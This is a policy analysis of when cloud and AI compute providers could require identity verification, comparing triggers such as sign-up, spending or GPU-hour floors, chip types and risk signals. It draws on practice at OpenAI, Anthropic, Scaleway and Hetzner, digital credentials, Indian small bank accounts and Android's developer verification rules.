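The bureau didn't calculate separate costs for small companies, but it noted that four large providers dominate the market and that 99% of telecoms resellers have fewer than 500 employees. Fixed costs like these would almost certainly burden small companies more. However, a small provider could have copied another company's program. The estimate assumes that nobody would do this or get an exemption, so it may be too high for small companies.

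In other ways the cost estimate is too low, because the bureau counted the time of managers and lawyers but left out software, secure storage and lost customers. The bureau also couldn't put a dollar value on the attacks the rule might prevent, so its analysis doesn't show whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

### Customers who give up or go elsewhere

Losing honest customers by asking for a document may matter more to a provider than the cost of checking those who stay. Companies that sell faster sign-up tools often publish figures on abandoned registrations, but high figures help them sell their products.

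The domain name study described earlier offers an independent clue. It linked restrictions on buyers to 63% fewer malicious names, but only 19% lower odds that a name was malicious. If both figures are right, the restrictions also went with roughly half as many ordinary names. This calculation is crude because the figures come from different analyses and some restrictions were meant to exclude certain honest buyers.

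One developer in the OpenAI thread, who was trying to start a company alone, wrote that unnecessary administration "really kills my time" and that they would make sure they had alternatives to OpenAI, even though finding them would take work. That is a much milder response than closing an account, but switching is much easier for someone who only wants an ordinary small server.

AWS could use its shorter sign-up to measure the effect of a card check quite precisely. If it randomly assigned customers to that version, it could compare how many people in each group finish signing up, how many become paying customers and how many turn out to be abusers. A provider could run the same experiment with a document check.

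### Proving a fact without handing over the document

People who want checks but worry about these burdens often suggest digital credentials. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* defines one as data about a person that the issuer has digitally signed. The credential works only on that person's device, and only after they unlock it with, for example, a PIN or fingerprint. A driving licence on a phone is the best-known example.

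The signature would remove one source of wrongful rejections, because a provider's software can check it mathematically instead of assessing whether a photograph of a plastic card looks genuine. Rufrano, policy director of the Digital Chamber, a trade association, notes that a person could also prove their age or place of residence without showing the rest of the document.

In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators confirmed that American banks may accept a mobile driving licence if it has not expired, shows the holder's nationality or residence, and includes a photograph or a similar safeguard. The guidance doesn't change the law or oblige any bank to accept one. *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses* (Pape, 2026) raises the problem of whether banks can read them. According to an analysis cited in *FinCEN Clears Path for Digital IDs in Bank Customer Verification,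 With Caveats* (PYMNTS, 2026), the licences could place new demands on banks. In March, the US standards agency published a draft guide with example systems that companies can choose to copy (NIST, 2026).

A 2024 law requires every EU country to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials, by the end of 2026, now only weeks away. Using the wallet is voluntary, and under the law people should be able to share only the facts a service needs. The EU is also drafting common standards for checking customers' identities under its money-laundering rules, covering both paper documents and the new digital credentials, according to Liang (2026), in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*.

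Most of this reduces the harm from leaks more than the harm from linking. A bank that accepts a mobile licence doesn't need a picture of the card, but it still has to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, so it learns the name. The 2024 cloud proposal used the same phrase, so a credential that hid the name would probably have failed its test too.

### How a one-person credential could work

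To stop somebody from opening fifty free trials, a provider doesn't need to know their name. It only needs to know that this person hasn't had a trial before. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove this. A simple version would work as follows:

1. A government office checks Maria's identity document and confirms that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Maria's phone picks a long secret number. The office signs it in scrambled form, so it never sees the number, and records that Maria has received her credential.
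3. When Maria opens an account with a provider, her phone combines the secret number with the provider's name to produce a tag. The same two inputs always give the same tag, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret.
4. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the office signed Maria's secret number and that the tag came from it.
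5. The provider checks the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If it is new, Maria gets her trial. If it belongs to a banned customer, she doesn't.

A second provider would receive a different tag, so the two providers couldn't tell that they shared a customer. The government office couldn't tell either, because it doesn't know the secret number.

This would block banned customers who return under a new email address. The provider would hold no identity documents or names, so a thief who broke into its systems couldn't steal them.

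### What such a credential can't do

The police can't use the credential to identify an offender afterwards. If a customer uses a rented server to attack a hospital, the police will get a tag from the provider, but the government office can't match it to anyone. The designers could add an encrypted copy of the customer's name that only a court could unlock. Customers would then have to trust the court and whoever guards the key, which a dissident might be unwilling to do.

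Separate tags also mean that two providers can't add up one person's use, so the credential wouldn't help them detect somebody who splits a large training job between them. Providers could solve this by asking large customers for an extra tag based on a shared label instead of each provider's name, so that the tags match across providers. Hobbyists would never need the extra tag because their use would be too small to matter.

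People could still lend or sell their credentials, as some people in Singapore registered SIM cards for others. Tying the credential to a phone makes this harder, but a person can hand over the phone and the PIN. The price might be fairly high, since each credential would give the buyer only one account per provider and the seller would lose access to any provider that banned the credential.

If Maria loses her phone and the office signs a new secret number, she gets new tags everywhere and can start again as a new customer. If the office refuses, she loses her credential for good. The office could compromise by allowing one replacement every year or two, but banned abusers could then return just as often. People who were wrongly banned would need a quicker way to appeal.

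The credential would do little for people who can't get an identity document, because the office has to check one before it signs the credential. It also depends on systems that much of the world doesn't have yet. In 2024, the World Bank counted 2.9 billion people without access to a digital identity they could use online. In the countries it surveyed that have such a system, only 32% of adults said they owned a digital identity, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. For now, a provider that accepted only credentials would exclude far more honest customers than one that asked for a passport.

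## Where a verification floor could sit

Supporters of stepped checks, the fourth view, accept that a verified name is sometimes useful but think most small customers never do anything that justifies collecting one. They would ask for an identity document only when a customer wants something riskier. Several companies already do this, though they ask at different points.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

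OpenAI bases its document check mainly on what a customer wants to use. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows the company to require verification before it gives access to certain products, features, models or programs. Some of these require proof of identity, some proof that a business exists, and some both.

The identity check requires a photo of an original government document and may require a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may be blocked. The earlier limit was one organisation every 90 days, so the rule seems to have become stricter. Someone with 500 fraudulent accounts would need 500 identities to verify them all.

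A customer who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps the access they already had, so a mistaken rejection does less harm. Even the best product in the US government's test rejected about one genuine person in ten. At OpenAI, such a person might not get access to a new model, but the software they had built would keep running. However, nobody can manually override a result, and some customers may have no chance to retry or appeal.

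OpenAI requires individuals who want special access for cybersecurity work to have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key before they can start the identity check. The key makes verified accounts harder to steal, since a thief who has only the password can't log in.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar document check for "a few use cases". A customer may face it when trying to use certain capabilities or during routine checks for abuse. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic allows several attempts, and customers who still fail can ask its staff to review the case.

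Anthropic introduced stricter checks for applicants to its education, security-research and startup programs after the distillation campaigns. It doesn't explain what applicants have to show, but tightening those programs burdens far fewer people than checking everyone would.

Neither company accepts mobile driving licences, although American regulators have told banks that they may accept them. So a customer who would rather share a digital credential still has to photograph the plastic card.

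### What compute providers ask for

The French cloud company Scaleway bases its checks on the machine a customer wants. According to Scaleway's *Organization quotas*, a customer with a valid payment method can run ten of its smallest development machines but can't rent a GPU machine. Once they verify their identity, they can rent one with a single L4 or L40S, which are among Nvidia's less powerful AI chips. Anyone who wants a machine with two L4s, or even one of the more powerful H100s, has to contact support. Scaleway's *How to verify your identity* calls the check optional, and a customer who only wants a small web server can skip it.

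To prevent spam, Scaleway also blocks outgoing email from its servers until the customer verifies their identity. It is less strict about running finished models. A verified customer can use up to three H100 machines through a service that runs models for them, without asking the support team.

Hetzner, a German company known for cheap servers, may ask for verification before it processes an order, according to its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024). The customer can either send a copy of an identity document or pay in advance with their own credit card. Hetzner looks most closely at first orders that are expensive or contain many items, and suggests that new customers start with a small order. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Hetzner has also adopted an automated check that uses a document and a selfie.

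Another German host, netcup, asks for verification after the first order. Customers have 14 days to complete it and can usually pay in advance instead, according to its *Identity verification with Stripe*.

Prepayment protects the host from an unpaid bill, but not a retailer the customer robs. Both German companies accept it in place of an identity document, so they probably use identity checks mainly to protect themselves from fraud. A government that wanted to trace attackers could accept prepayment only if the card reliably led to a name. Vultr, an American provider, says a valid payment method "verifies your identity", yet it accepts cryptocurrency, which may not be traceable to anyone.

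### Checking at sign-up or at the first payment

Different events trigger a document check at these companies. The broadest trigger is opening an account, though in 2026 Ginernet, a small host, extended its check to existing customers too. LowEndBox, a website about cheap hosting, reported that customers had until July 13 to complete a check that included a selfie or lose access to Ginernet's new control panel. Those who complied got a €5 credit.

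An identity check on every account would cover the trial servers that gift-card thieves used and the thousands of free accounts that cryptocurrency miners opened. It would also cover every student who wanted to try a server for an afternoon. Abusers could get around it with a bought identity or a stolen account. The provider could easily apply the rule, because it knows when somebody opens an account.

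Checking identity at the first payment would spare people on free tiers and trials. As long as those offers exclude AI chips, nobody could rent one without passing the check. But the check would burden a customer who spends $5 as much as one who spends $5 million. It would also miss abuse on free accounts, and an abuser could avoid it by moving from one trial to the next.

The provider would also have to define what counts as a payment. A temporary hold on a card presumably wouldn't, and a bill paid with startup credit might not either. Timing matters too, because an attacker who needs a server for one afternoon can ignore a request for a document if the server is already running and the customer has 14 days to respond.

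### Checking by spending or computing use

A provider could instead check a customer's identity only once their spending passed some level, say $1,000 in a month. This would exempt most hobbyists and include most people running large AI jobs, but it would also include a volunteer whose website suddenly became popular. The provider already calculates spending for billing, although the figures can lag behind actual use by several hours.

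The floor would have to count use at the list price, before credits. Otherwise a startup using $100,000 of free computing would appear to have spent nothing. A fixed dollar amount also buys more computing as chips improve, so customers could do more each year before reaching the floor. If the provider paused the account at $1,000 until the customer responded, the rule would also limit accidental bills, such as the $6,531 that the hobbyist's AI agent ran up in a day.

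A floor in GPU-hours would target AI work more directly. One chip running nonstop for a year uses 8,760 GPU-hours, so somebody who rents one chip at a time could never reach a floor of 10,000 a year. Ten thousand GPU-hours is about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Providers can measure GPU-hours from billing records, but they have to adjust for the type of chip, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

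This floor would miss attacks launched from ordinary servers and brief jobs on one GPU, such as removing a published model's safeguards. Customers could evade it by splitting work among accounts, and it would wrongly flag small companies that merely run a popular chatbot.

Software might reduce those false alarms by working out what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used. But researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, and real customers' work is more varied. The paper warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A provider could tolerate more errors if a mistake only meant asking a customer for a document, because that does less damage.

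### Checking by chip or cluster

One advantage of Scaleway's trigger is that the check comes before the customer can use the machine. The provider controls which machines it hands out and needs no running total. AWS already has the means to do this, since, according to its *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a request above an account's quota fails.

The burden on individuals depends on which hardware triggers a check. A rule covering every GPU would require a hobbyist to show a document to rent a single L4, while a rule covering only large linked clusters would affect hardly any individuals. Heim and colleagues suggest that each provider list the hardware it offers that could train a leading model at a reasonable cost and speed, and verify the identity of anyone who wants to use it. They expect the list to be short because providers tend to specialise in a few configurations.

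A customer could avoid a cluster rule by renting separate machines and connecting them over the internet, though training would be slower. They could also rent weaker chips for longer. The provider would have to update the list as new chips came out and training methods improved. Neither version would cover an attacker who needs only an ordinary server.

### Checking when something looks wrong

The sixth trigger is a sign of risk. The hosting company Netrouting screens every customer in the background for as long as they have an account, but asks only some of them for documents, according to its *Verify Your Account (KYC / KYB)* (2026). Google Cloud analyses a new customer's network and browser, and may refuse prepaid or virtual cards.

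This approach can address free-trial abuse without burdening most students. It is hardest on people who protect their privacy. Google Cloud tells customers who have trouble signing up to turn off their VPN, and Hetzner advises new customers to avoid VPNs and, if possible, free email addresses. Someone in a country that censors the internet may have good reason to use both.

A careful abuser can still make an account look ordinary. The signals are easy to collect but hard to turn into a legal rule. Two providers may judge the same person differently, and if they explain exactly why, abusers learn what to change. A regulator can more easily test whether a company checked the identity of everyone above 10,000 GPU-hours than whether it was suspicious enough.

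### Adding up linked accounts

A floor based on spending or GPU-hours needs a rule for linked accounts. Without one, a person can avoid verification by splitting their use across accounts, up to the floor multiplied by the number of accounts they can open. With a floor of 10,000 GPU-hours, someone with seven accounts just below it could run a 10^23 FLOP job without showing an identity document.

Scaleway applies its quotas to each organisation, while OpenAI lets each person verify only one account. OpenAI's rule is harder to get around, but a company can enforce it only among people who have already shown a document, so the company can't use it to decide who should have to show one. For accounts below the floor, the provider has to rely on the clues described earlier.

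If two accounts pay with the same card, they probably belong to one person or household, and the provider could add up their use. A shared network is much weaker evidence. If the 200 students in the earlier example each used 50 GPU-hours, they would together reach exactly 10,000, and the provider might demand 200 passports under a rule meant for large customers. It could instead ask the university to vouch for the class. Since fraudsters have posed as students, the provider should contact the university directly rather than rely on a letter from a student.

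Once the provider has linked the accounts, it also has to decide whom to check. If one person controls all 500, there is no other holder to respond to a check. The provider could freeze the accounts and let any genuine owners come forward, which would stop the abuse even if nobody learned who was behind it.

### Five customers

The table applies the six triggers to five customers. It uses the floors suggested above, $1,000 a month at list price and 10,000 GPU-hours a year, and assumes a GPU-hour costs $3.

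| Trigger | Student on a trial without AI chips | Hobbyist spending $200 a month on one chip | Two-person company with $100,000 in startup credits | 500 linked trial accounts | AI agent opening an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | Check | Check | Check | 500 checks | Check, which a person has to complete |
| First payment | No check | Check | No check until the credits run out | No check | Check when it first pays |
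| $1,000 a month | No check | No check | Check, if credits count | Check, if the provider adds them up | No check at first |
| 10,000 GPU-hours a year | No check | No check (800 hours) | Check (up to 33,000 hours) | No check (no AI chips) | No check at first |
| Particular chips | No check | Check if any GPU counts, but not if only clusters do | Check if it rents a listed chip or cluster | No check | Check if it asks for them |
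| Signs of risk | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, after a large first order | Check, if the provider spots the link | Possible |

The student has to show an identity document only if the provider checks everyone or something looks wrong. Whether the hobbyist is checked depends mostly on whether the provider counts a single GPU as a risk. The hobbyist's 800 GPU-hours a year come to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a provider worried about customers training leading models has no reason to check them.

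The 500 trials would be worth $150,000 at $300 each, but neither trigger based on AI chips would apply to them. A provider that checked only its large GPU customers would therefore need a second trigger for abuse of cheap or free machines. Adding up spending across accounts would work if the provider could link them in time.

The result for the agent depends on whether there is a person behind it. In April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, began letting agents open accounts for their users (Cloudflare, 2026). The payments company Stripe helped design the system. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reports that an agent can also start a paid subscription without anyone entering card details. Stripe vouches for the user's identity and passes on a payment token, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Agents can now create Cloudflare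 accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (2026).

A compute provider could rely on Stripe's verification of a user, as it relies on a bank's check of a cardholder. How reliable that is depends on what Stripe has verified, which for some users might be little more than a card. Doolpa's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) describes a default spending cap of $100 a month for each provider. That would keep an agent well below a $1,000 floor at any one provider, although an agent using ten providers could spend $1,000 a month in total.

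Cloudflare has also created temporary accounts for agents that would otherwise get stuck at sign-up, and its software tells the agent about this option. An account opened without sign-up gives the provider very little information to use if the agent misbehaves. Providers that allow such accounts could keep them short-lived and very limited until a person claims them.

### Whether startup credits deserve a stricter rule

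Two companies that each use $100,000 of computing in a year could train the same models on the same machines, even if one pays with its own money and the other uses startup credits. A rule meant to find dangerous AI work should therefore treat them alike.

Fraud is a better reason to be stricter with credits. A dishonest paying customer still has to pay, while a fake startup can get $100,000 of free computing with a convincing application. The Commerce Department estimated that a manual identity check would cost about $39. At that price, checking every applicant would pay for itself if it prevented one fraudulent $100,000 award in about 2,600 applications. For a $300 trial, it would have to prevent one fraud in about every eight sign-ups. These figures use list prices. A provider's own costs are lower, so checks would need to prevent somewhat more fraud in both cases, but the awards would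 still be far more worth checking than the trials.

The extra burden is also smaller, because applicants already submit their company's details and the provider only has to confirm them. OpenAI's business check may compare those details with official registration or tax records, and may require evidence that the person is authorised to act for the business. Evidence of authorisation matters because the gift-card thieves impersonated real charities. A registry check would have confirmed that the charities existed, but would not have shown whether the thieves worked for them.

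Such a rule could shut out founders who have a working product but no registered company. A provider could give them a small award after checking their personal documents, and release the rest once they register. Paying out any large award in stages would also limit the loss if the provider later discovered fraud.

None of this clearly requires a law, since the provider bears the cost of a stolen award and so already has a reason to check applicants.

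### Small accounts in finance

American banks have to identify every account holder, but financial rules elsewhere often allow lighter checks for small sums. In India, someone without an identity document can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature made in front of a bank employee. The account can receive up to 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000) a year and hold up to 50,000 rupees at any time. It lasts for 12 months, or 24 if the holder shows that they have applied for an identity document.

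India's non-bank finance companies can offer a similar account, and two of their rules would suit a verification floor for cloud accounts. The company must count all of a customer's accounts together. It must also warn customers who reach 80% of the limit that they will need to provide documents, much as Egan and Heim propose for large computing customers.

The bank's version requires the customer to appear in person, a protection that a cloud company lacks. Nobody could open several accounts a minute at a bank counter, as the cryptocurrency miners' software did online. A cloud provider that copied only the spending limits would leave out the stronger protection.

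The European Union's rules on prepaid cards show another weakness of a floor based on value. EU law let issuers skip some identity checks on cards that held small amounts. In 2018 the EU cut the main limit from €250 to €150, because anonymous cards were easy to use in financing terrorist attacks, and excluded online payments above €50 from the exemption. A terrorist attack can cost very little, so the sum on a card was a poor guide to the harm it could finance. The price of a server is likewise a poor guide to the harm a hacker could do with it.

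Under international standards against money laundering, a bank should identify a customer whenever it suspects laundering, even when the sum is below the usual threshold. A cloud rule could likewise exempt small customers by default but let providers demand an identity document from anyone they suspect. A cloud customer might still ignore the request, because they would lose less by abandoning the account than a bank customer with money in theirs.

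### Android's accounts for hobbyists

Google recently created a verification floor for hobbyists. It wants to identify the developers of apps installed on Android phones, including apps from outside its own store. Google's *Android developer verification* says this should make it harder for anyone it catches spreading harmful apps to keep doing so. That is also the main argument for identifying cloud customers.

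The rules took effect on September 30, 2026, for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Google will begin extending them to every country in January 2027 and will gradually cover every source of apps, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Developers have three options:

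| Option | What the developer has to show | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | Government identity document | None on the number of devices |
| Limited account for students and hobbyists | Google account with two-step login, legal name and address | 50 devices |
| No registration | Nothing | Users have to change a setting, restart the phone and wait 24 hours before they can install such apps |

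Google's limited distribution account for Android developers is free but not anonymous. *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* requires a payments profile with the developer's legal name and address, but not a government document. Most small cloud accounts work much the same way.

Many developers and digital-rights groups oppose the whole system. Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), an open letter from 54 organisations, warns that governments might ask to see the resulting database of all Android developers. It adds that Google would gain the power to disable any app, and that people in countries under sanctions might be unable to register. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which signed the letter, asks why Google needs to see a developer's driving licence to judge whether an app is safe.

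The letter dates from February, before the limited accounts launched in August. The accounts resolve the complaints about fees and identity documents for people with very small audiences, but a developer still has to register with Google under a legal name. Android Authority called the device limit a major catch for independent developers who give their apps away. A volunteer whose free app has 10,000 users must show an identity document, despite earning nothing from the app.

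Google has already raised the limit from 20 devices to 50, as Pogorelec notes. A developer who outgrows it can move to a full account but can't move back, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. A cloud provider could be more forgiving and delete a customer's identity document if their use fell below the floor again.

The option for unregistered apps hasn't satisfied critics either. Keep Android Open counts ten steps in the process and notes that Google can change or remove the option without the user's consent. Keverenge reports that 82% of respondents to an Android Authority poll called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of an Android news site are not typical phone owners. The campaign overstates the restriction when it says the system will block all apps from unregistered developers, since a determined user can still install them.

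Google's limit caps how many people an app can harm, which a GPU-hour floor does not do. An app on 50 phones can harm only the owners of those phones, but a server that has used no GPU-hours can be used to attack thousands of people. A cloud provider could get closer to Google's approach by restricting what unverified servers can do to others, as Scaleway does when it blocks outgoing email. Blocking email would stop a spammer but not the gift-card thieves, who only needed to log in to a retailer's systems.

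The limit also needs a rule for linked accounts. Someone with 100 limited accounts could reach 5,000 phones, unless Google noticed that the accounts belonged to one person.

It is too early to tell whether the rules have reduced harmful apps. Pogorelec reports Google's claim that registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs. This suggests that few users will notice the change, but it doesn't show how many hobbyists will be affected, because thousands of tiny apps could together account for less than 1% of installs. A cloud company that measured the burden of its checks by revenue would overlook small customers in the same way.
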